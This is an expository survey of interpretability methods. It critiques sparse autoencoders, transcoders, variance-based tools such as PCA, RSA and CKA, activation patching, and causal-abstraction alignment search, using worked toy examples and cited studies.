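Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger dictionary brings an autoencoder closer to the full list of a network's features. They moved latents between autoencoders of different sizes, mainly eight for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding some latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so these latents carried information it had missed. For example, one latent for the phrase "make sure" had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Other latents repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had, and adding them made its reconstruction worse unless the researchers first removed similar latents.

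The larger dictionaries were more complete, but their latents were not always simpler. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can then describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but only one needs to be active if each of the nine combinations has its own latent. If the dictionary has room for all nine, the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent even if the network represents blue and square separately.

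Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled latents from smaller dictionaries.

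These results are good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations. They don't show that the parts are the network's basic features, because the second autoencoder has its own dictionary size and sparsity level and explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one for the task. This is sensible if the task provides a measure of success, but it gives little guidance to someone who only wants to know what features a network has.

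### The right output by the wrong route

An autoencoder only describes activations, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse latents, so researchers use it to describe what the layer computes. A sparsity penalty can make that description false even when the transcoder's predictions are accurate.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this repeated input and produced the whole output, and the latents for the three separate positions changed so that they stayed off for it. The transcoder now used one active latent instead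 of three, although the original layer has no special mechanism for that input.

Such latents arise only with both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty. To prevent them, Olah proposes making the transcoder match both the layer's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. In the example, this removed the memorised latent but slightly distorted others. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. Real networks do memorise some inputs, so a latent for one repeated phrase may be accurate.

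A transcoder that spans several layers has more freedom to reach the model's output through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical network, such transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In real language models, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. This evidence is preliminary, and disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

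### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether four autoencoder designs could find the features in synthetic data when given the correct number of features and the correct sparsity level. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. The designs were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

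When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's BatchTopK autoencoder recovered every feature once L0 was right, but they had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. In the same space, 3,200 features must overlap, which leaves many more ways to rebuild an activation from the wrong vectors.

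Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The limit was only roughly right for the data, because each feature was present or absent independently and the number of active features varied, usually between about 15 and 25. BatchTopK's weaker assumption, an average of 20 active features, was exactly right, but at least in this test it led to a far worse result.

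The researchers then made the frequencies more realistic, with the most common features up to about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. The number of active features varied about as much as before, but combinations of features were no longer equally likely. TopK's prior assumes they are, and that mismatch may explain part of the drop. Rare features also provide fewer training examples and contribute little to the squared error, so the test can't separate these causes.

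A strong prior can therefore help a lot when it suits the data, but this doesn't make TopK the best choice for language models. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its advantage to their simplified data, partly because TopK did little better on real activations than versions of itself with random parts. Measuring reconstruction would not have revealed the advantage, because all four designs explained about 71% of the variance with realistic frequencies.

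## Treating large signals as important ones

An autoencoder trained on squared error gains little from rebuilding a weak signal, which may be one reason some designs recover only the most frequent features. Two other common tools also favour strong signals. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Analysts usually plot or keep only the first few components. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs are close together or far apart in both.

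All three weight a feature by how much variance it causes in the activations. Anyone who uses them to find out which features matter in a network therefore assumes that variance tracks importance. A few researchers make this assumption explicit. *ICON decomposition* (2026), for example, tests concept-scoring methods against a "ground truth" that it defines as each concept's share of the variance in a layer.

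### Ninety per cent of the activation, half of the output

Let a and b be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Suppose the activation is (3a, b), and the output is one third of the first coordinate plus the second, or a + b. The coordinates have variances 9 and 1, so PCA ranks the first highest, with 90% of the total. An analyst who keeps only that coordinate preserves 90% of the activation's variance but changes the output from a + b to a, which has half the variance. The output weights compensate for the smaller scale of b, but PCA does not use them.

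RSA does worse on this example. The four possible inputs form six pairs. The distance between a pair's activations is 2 if only b differs, 6 if only a differs and about 6.3 if both do. The table shows how these distances correlate with those in three other networks.

| Activation of the other network | Its output | Correlation with the distances in (3a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (3a, 0) | a | 0.998 |
| (0, b) | b | −0.44 |
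| (a, 3b) | a + b | −0.38 |

The network in the last row has its weights adjusted so that it computes exactly the same output as the original. Under RSA, it looks very different from the original, while a network that ignores b looks almost identical to it.

Other similarity scores depend less on variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out how several scores change when random noise of the same variance replaces one component. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular relative of RSA, weights each component by the square of its variance, so it is still 81/82, or 0.99, when noise replaces b in the example. Normalized Bures similarity uses the variance itself and gives 0.90. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other, gives 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a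 CKA score close enough to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes match, but 0.99 isn't close enough in this example.

### Features learned equally well

A real network might give more variance to the features it relies on more, in which case treating large signals as important would do little harm. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to report several independent features through separate outputs, so that each feature mattered equally.

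In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples. The researchers then fit a linear regression from each feature's value to the activations in the last layer before the outputs. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one about 5%, according to their follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers kept only the top two principal components of those activations, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its answers on the hard one were no better than guessing until they kept at least four.

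Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. Another part came from the measurement. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in several ways, which leave different intermediate patterns in the activations, and a regression on the final yes-or-no answer misses most of them. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern related to its four inputs. They could count these patterns only because they knew which inputs the hard feature used.

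Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The researchers point out that training updates a network less often for rare features, so the network learns them later. But there would be some difference even if the network represented both features by equally large shifts. If a yes-or-no feature moves the activation by a distance d and is present in a fraction p of cases, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance, which is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one.

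In transformers, features also tended to take up more variance if they came earlier in the model's output or had more possible values. Easier features didn't always take up more variance, however. Ordinary convolutional networks gave the most variance to an object's colour, the easiest feature to learn, but ResNets, which add each block's result to a running total, gave the most to shape, the hardest. With moderate dropout, some small networks gave slightly more variance to the hard feature by the end of training. An analyst therefore can't simply correct for a fixed bias towards easy features.

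### One component that hides the rest

These networks were small and their tasks artificial, but variance is often far more lopsided in real language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that the top principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. This component comes from massive activations, a few enormous values that appear on certain tokens, often the first in a text, and draw attention from other tokens.

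A component this large makes reconstruction scores hard to interpret. If the component accounts for a share w of the variance and an autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. In the example w is 0.9, so an autoencoder that missed half of b's variance would still explain 95% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top component.

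The top component can also matter very little at most positions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined a late layer of GPT-2 Small, where this component mainly separates the first token of a text from the rest. At all later positions, they replaced its value with one from another text. This barely changed the model's predictions, and had less effect than doing the same to any of the next 29 components.

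Keeping only the large components badly damages a model's predictions, as Salfati (2026) found in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study of how far language models can be compressed. In GPT-2's middle blocks, eight of the 768 components hold about 95% of the variance. Keeping only those eight raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256, with about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. Massive activations probably account for much of these high percentages.

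Salfati explains the damage by defining a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. The formula is sensible and, with the sensitivity squared, gives a and b equal importance in the linear example: 9 × (1/3)² = 1 for a and 1 × 1² = 1 for b. Salfati also found that GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to all 768 directions. With equal sensitivities, importance would be as concentrated as the variance, not spread broadly as Salfati concluded, so the perplexity results are better evidence than the explanation.

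### Comparing networks with one another and with brains

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied how unequal variance affects comparisons between systems. Using RSA, they compared a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The network trained on both looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones. Networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks trained on exactly the same hard features, even though the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks at all.

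Neuroscientists use the same tools to judge whether an artificial network processes information as a brain does. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that very different network designs may match brain recordings about equally well because the simplest features dominate the activations in every design. They also question the "noise ceiling". Researchers measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as the best score a model could get. But if two people compute the same thing through incompatible patterns of activity, a model could reach the ceiling and still lack that computation.

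Whether brains have the same bias is unknown, but there is evidence that data can score highly while lacking important information. Cloos and colleagues adjusted random numbers until they scored close to the maximum for similarity to recordings from monkey brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the movement of dots. Artificial data with a CKA score near 1 still contained less information than the recordings about which one the monkeys had to attend to.

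In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) found that weak components can also be consistent between people. They aligned brain scans from different people, who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs, and tested the match on photographs not used for the alignment. People shared many more components than the few strong ones that RSA detects. The weak components are therefore unlikely to be only noise, but, as with probes, this doesn't show that the brain uses them.

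### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption, the most extreme case that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted value, which decrypts to the result the same step would have produced on the original data.

A toy version that handles only addition shows how this can work. It encrypts a digit by adding a secret random digit, called the key, and keeping only the last digit of the sum. With keys 4 and 9, the numbers 3 and 5 become 7 and 4. Adding these and keeping the last digit gives 1. The keys add up to 13, whose last digit is 3, and subtracting 3 from 1 (going back past 0 to 9) gives 8, which is 3 + 5. Because each key is random, each encrypted digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the original digit was, so PCA, RSA or a probe applied to the encrypted digits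 alone would find no trace of the 3, the 5 or the 8. Full schemes can carry out any calculation this way.

The case proves that a system can compute systematically without any pattern these tools could read, but it gives little reason to expect this in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits may lead brains and networks to use simpler formats. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would make a network's intermediate results unreadable to its own later layers, either. The hard feature in their experiments was weak but not hidden in this sense, because the network's last layer could read it directly.

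### What a large signal does tell an analyst

Large features are often real parts of the computation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in a network that computed an easy feature and a hard one. For each feature, they added or subtracted the average difference between activations with and without it. This reversed the network's output for that feature on every test example, and changed its output for the other feature only when the intervention was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller change than the easy one. Variance may therefore indicate how much disturbance a feature can withstand, which matters for steering networks and making them robust.

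Large features also influence what a network learns next. The researchers trained new classifiers on the activations of a finished network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when both were weakly predictive, but relied increasingly on the easy one as both became more predictive. Variance can therefore help someone who plans to fine-tune a model predict what the new version will learn.

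Ignoring variance would also cause problems. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of the layer they studied must be irrelevant to the output, because the network gives only two answers. An analysis that counted every dimension equally would consist mostly of noise. These are good reasons to keep measuring variance, but they don't justify concluding that a feature is unimportant because it is small.

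### Weighting features by their effect

To find what affects a model's output, one can measure that effect directly. Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders to preserve GPT-2's predictions instead of its activations. For about the same loss of accuracy, these autoencoders needed 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for a standard one. But matching the output does not guarantee that the model reaches it in the usual way. Activations in later layers differed considerably from the originals, and training with another random seed produced quite different latents. Adding a squared error on the later layers largely fixed both problems, but it also reintroduced the weighting by variance in those layers.

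Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, replaces ordinary distance with one based on predictions. For a small change δ to an activation, the change in the model's next-token probabilities is approximately

½ δᵀGδ

where G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Unlike the distances in RSA, this quantity does not depend on how a network happens to scale its activations. Across ten language models, the distances between their predictions for different texts had an average rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations.

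The formula holds only for small changes. Any distance based on outputs also ignores differences in activations that don't affect the output. In the example, the activations (3, −1) and (−3, 1) both give an output of 0, so the distance between them would be zero, even though a and b each have opposite signs in the two cases. That is correct for someone who cares only about the output, but someone who wants to know whether the network tracks a and b separately would miss the difference.

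The J-lens, which translates activations into words, weights directions by their average effect on what the model writes, now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. The part that the lens could express accounted for only 6% to 7% of a concept's variance. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped in a different item at every token. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally strong swap of the rest did so in 5%.

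This is striking evidence against using variance as a measure of importance, at least for what a model can report. But the comparison favours the lens, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words and the test also measures words. The lens assumes that the effects of small changes predict the effects of large ones, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It also averages over a thousand ordinary texts, so a direction that matters a lot in one rare situation could get a low score.

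Other methods have to estimate effects because measuring all of them would take too long. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weights into parts and trains a function to predict which parts can be removed without changing the output. It penalises the function for marking parts as necessary, so the estimates also favour explanations with few active parts.

Even directly measuring a latent's effect can mislead if the autoencoder has split the activation into the wrong pieces. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions became when they deleted each one. In the five worst-affected models, on average 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained with a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. The autoencoders had rebuilt the huge top component from several latents whose other parts cancelled out. For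 example, 1.5 × (1, 1) plus 1.5 × (1, −1) gives (3, 0). Deleting the second term leaves (1.5, 1.5), which has a signal in the second coordinate that the original activation never contained. Deleting one of these latents does make the output worse, but it does so by breaking the cancellation.

To fix this, they remove the top component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then had a match. This is appropriate when the top component consists mostly of massive activations, but someone has to judge whether it does. An autoencoder trained this way on (3a, b) would have no latent for a, because a would be removed as the top component.

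## Causal tests and the map from network to algorithm

A probe can read information that the rest of the network ignores. An intervention, by contrast, changes an activation and can alter the output only if later layers respond to the change. Even if the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the analyst may not have found how the network encodes a property, because the conclusion can depend on which part of the activation the analyst changes and what they put there.

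### Patching and the replacement value

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The analyst runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activation of one component, such as a layer, then runs the model on the second prompt with the saved activation substituted for that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

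Ablation tests how a network behaves without a component. The removed value must be replaced with something, as missing pixels must be in attribution. The simplest replacement is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network's components. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. Analysts can also add random noise, or search for the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

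Suppose a network's output is z² + c. The component z is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and c is always 5, so the output is always 6. The table shows the output after each kind of ablation.

| Component ablated | Zero | Mean | Value from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| c | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Whether the two components look important or irrelevant depends on the replacement. The mean of z is 0, a value that z never takes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that, in general, mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects of different replacements.

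For c, the mean and resampled values are the same as the original. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts this as an advantage, because these two methods delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. An analyst can then study one language task without also removing general grammar. But the choice of inputs also limits what the analyst can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of two prompts that differ only in naming Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Patching between them can't find a component that recognises political leaders, because that component responds to both names in the same way.

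The replacement value also affects results in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when other heads stop working. It ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, then measured how often a backup ranked above another head (random ranking would give 0.5). The score was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values, 0.699 with Gaussian noise and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements, so a better-designed test can make the choice of replacement matter less.

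### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching a whole component shows that it matters, but not what it computes. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The test is whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

In a common test case, the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, so the answer is (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). One candidate algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, left then right, and compares the results. For the input A, A, B, C, the left pair is equal and the right pair isn't, so the answer is "false". For D, E, F, F, the answer is also "false". If the algorithm processes the first input but uses the left result from the second, both results are "unequal" and the answer is "true". A network that implements this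 algorithm should also answer "true" when the analyst transfers the matching part of its activation from the second input to the first. This prediction is demanding because neither input produces "true" by itself.

The matching part need not be a set of units. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to look:

1. Run the network on both inputs and save the activations at one layer.
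2. Apply an alignment map to both activations. In the original method this is a rotation, so each new coordinate corresponds to a direction in activation space.
3. In the first activation, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the second.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish.
5. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

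The analyst then tests the finished map on new pairs. The share of interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA. If the variable has only one coordinate, with direction v of length 1, patching from activation h_A into h_B gives

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

This assumes that the variable lies along a straight direction, and that the network normally uses any direction that produces the right answers.

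### A direction that works without being used

The second assumption can fail with only two units. Suppose h1 carries the variable but nothing reads it, while the output reads h2, which is always 0 on real data. The activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) then both give an output of 0. Patching h1 from the first into the second gives (1, 0), and patching h2 replaces 0 with 0, so neither patch changes the output. But patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, does change it. The two activations have the values 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the second activation. This produces (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

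Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected and h2 dormant. The diagonal mixes them, so the difference in h1 moves h2 to a value it never takes on real data. An analyst looking only at the output would conclude that the network uses the diagonal to pass on the variable.

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the name. The feed-forward part of layer 8, or MLP, seemed to contribute almost nothing. It has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

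Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it is reversed on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
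| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, but the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the MLP direction as an illusion and the residual-stream direction, which they also checked in other ways, as a success.

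In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes reflect how networks arrange information, and that a method should be able to discover them. Real inputs also vary along disconnected directions, so a good direction may well have a disconnected part.

They support this with a three-unit network from the original paper, whose activations are (x, 0, x) and whose output is 2h2 + h3. The third unit carries the signal. Patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5, but patching only its connected part gives 1.8, so the test appears to reject the right answer. However, the patching formula requires rescaling the connected part to length 1, and this calculation omits that step. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the illusory direction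 (1, 1, 0), because the connected parts of both point along (0, 2, 1). The test can't separate the two in this network with or without rescaling. It is more informative for an MLP with 768 outputs, where different directions usually have different connected parts.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the 46.7% in advance, on the grounds that several components often share a job and three such effects together would reverse the answer. (The two sides were not entirely separate. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticises.)

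The low share of changed answers is inconclusive, because a component can contribute to an answer without determining it. A harder problem for Makelov and colleagues is that the same network allows two descriptions. In the two-unit example, one can say that the variable never reaches the output, or that it travels along both diagonals, whose effects on the output always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in a toy network, where one can rotate the axes freely. They think the second description is implausible for real models, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain a pair of directions that cancel. This seems a good reason to distrust the MLP direction, but it rests on a judgement about how networks are likely to work rather than on the patch.

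### When a part has more effect than the whole

A simpler warning sign in the MLP result is that patching the learned direction changed the output much more than patching the whole activation, which contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that if an analyst splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole, at least approximately for small changes. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-unit example, patching along the other diagonal gives (0, −1). The two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, and patching the whole activation has an effect of 0.

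The usual training objective favours such parts. DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the patch's effect matches that of patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single DAS direction had 3.0 times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error aimed at the effect of changing the whole input, the patch's effect moved close to that target in tests across fourteen models.

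Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, inside the networks, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole activation in most of the places they tested, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. On the benchmark CausalGym, the median DAS score is two to three times that of whole-activation patching, and they attribute this lead to the same kind of excess.

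A large excess is a reason for further tests, but it doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also exceeded its whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), and other evidence supports that direction. The comparison is easy to run because patching the whole activation requires no training, and it would have immediately shown that the MLP direction needed further tests.

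### Any algorithm in almost any network

Rotations are only one kind of alignment map. Some networks might encode a variable along a curve, so it seems reasonable to allow more flexible maps, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction the test becomes empty. For any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five conditions, there is an alignment map under which every interchange intervention gives the algorithm's answer. The conditions are:

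- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

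The proof builds a map that works like a look-up table. Since every input has its own activation, the map can give each input a code in which any single coordinate identifies the input. Input 17 might get the code (17, 17) and input 42 the code (42, 42). The input determines every variable in the algorithm, so each variable can have its own coordinate. An intervention that replaces the first coordinate of input 17's code with that of input 42 produces (42, 17), which is not the code of any real input. The map can therefore send this code to any unused activation, and the proof uses one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer, which the third condition ensures is always available. Repeating this layer by layer covers the whole algorithm.

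Here, the map contains the algorithm's output for every intervention, and the network only has to be able to produce those outputs.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training finds such maps. In small three-layer networks for the equality task, they compared two kinds of map: rotations and a flexible, reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which one might take as evidence about where the network stores the two equality results. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even on networks with random weights, IIA exceeded 80% with the most flexible map, on a task with two possible answers.

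The flexible map did not work for every algorithm. When the proposed variable was a copy of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% for all maps. The researchers attribute this to the map still being too small, because the activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names were repeated. The flexible map reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and the proof doesn't cover this result.

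### Reasons to restrict the map

Sutter and colleagues discuss an important reply to their theorem, which is that proving a map exists does not show that training can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, as one would expect from a look-up table. The same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. To reveal it, the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in something the map could have memorised.

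Another reply is that the complexity of the map is informative. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to put the variable into a form that can be recovered with simpler maps.

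This is a good reason to report results for several maps, but it doesn't settle how complex a map may be, a question that also arises in the debate over probes. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because results with these maps follow the model's own performance most closely, but they say they can't justify this preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may also partly learn the task themselves.

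*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the framework, offers some empirical support for linear maps. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This support is limited because researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which would miss many exceptions.

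One can also restrict which coordinates a map may mix. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) starts with a representation in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. It proves that a reversible change preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks if it only transforms coordinates within blocks or moves them to new positions, and that any other reversible change breaks at least one.

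For example, let x1 and x2 be two concepts that can each be 0 or 1. Replace x1 with y1, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and keep y2 = x2. Setting the first concept to 0 now requires copying y2 into y1, so the right value for y1 depends on the second concept. Setting y1 to 0 would instead make the two concepts equal. The theorem shows which recodings are safe once the blocks are right, but an analyst can't use it to check whether they are.

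### Activations that no input produces

The two-unit illusion depends on the activation (0, 1), which never occurs on real data. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often produce activations unlike natural ones. As a separate example, suppose the real activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The researchers also tested DAS, sparse autoencoders and patches along the difference between two averages. With each method, the changed activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed among themselves.

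Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a shift matters depends on the claim. It is harmless to a claim about the output if the next layers ignore it or if it cancels out by the final layer, but a shift that cancels out could still invalidate a claim about a layer in between. A shift can also mislead if it activates a pathway that real inputs leave unused, or if it changes behaviour in situations the analyst did not test.

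They reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made patched activations more natural without lowering IIA. In artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also improved results on unfamiliar inputs.

But the penalty would not fix the problem with an unrestricted alignment map. If a real input leads the network to answer "true", activations extremely close to that input's activation normally do too. The look-up table in Sutter and colleagues' proof could patch in these nearby activations, and all of them would look natural. An analyst needs to limit both the map and the activations, because the two limits address different problems.

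### What an imperfect score can reveal

Real alignments usually score between chance and 100%, and the average doesn't show why. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for the inputs on which an alignment works. The method connects two inputs if patching succeeds in both directions, then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute (o1 and o2) or o3, where each of the three conditions was true half the time. DAS found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The alignment worked within a group of inputs on which "o1 and o2" was almost always false. On those inputs the answer is almost always the same as o3, so a place that stores only o3 looks as if it stores the answer.

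The score fits this explanation. If the place holds only o3, the patched network computes "(o1 and o2) or o3" with o1 and o2 from the first input and o3 from the second. The result matches the second input's answer whenever the second input's o3 is true, which is half the time. Otherwise it matches only if "o1 and o2" has the same value for both inputs, which has probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 0.81. An analyst who saw only the 0.78 might have reported that layer 7 mostly represents the answer.

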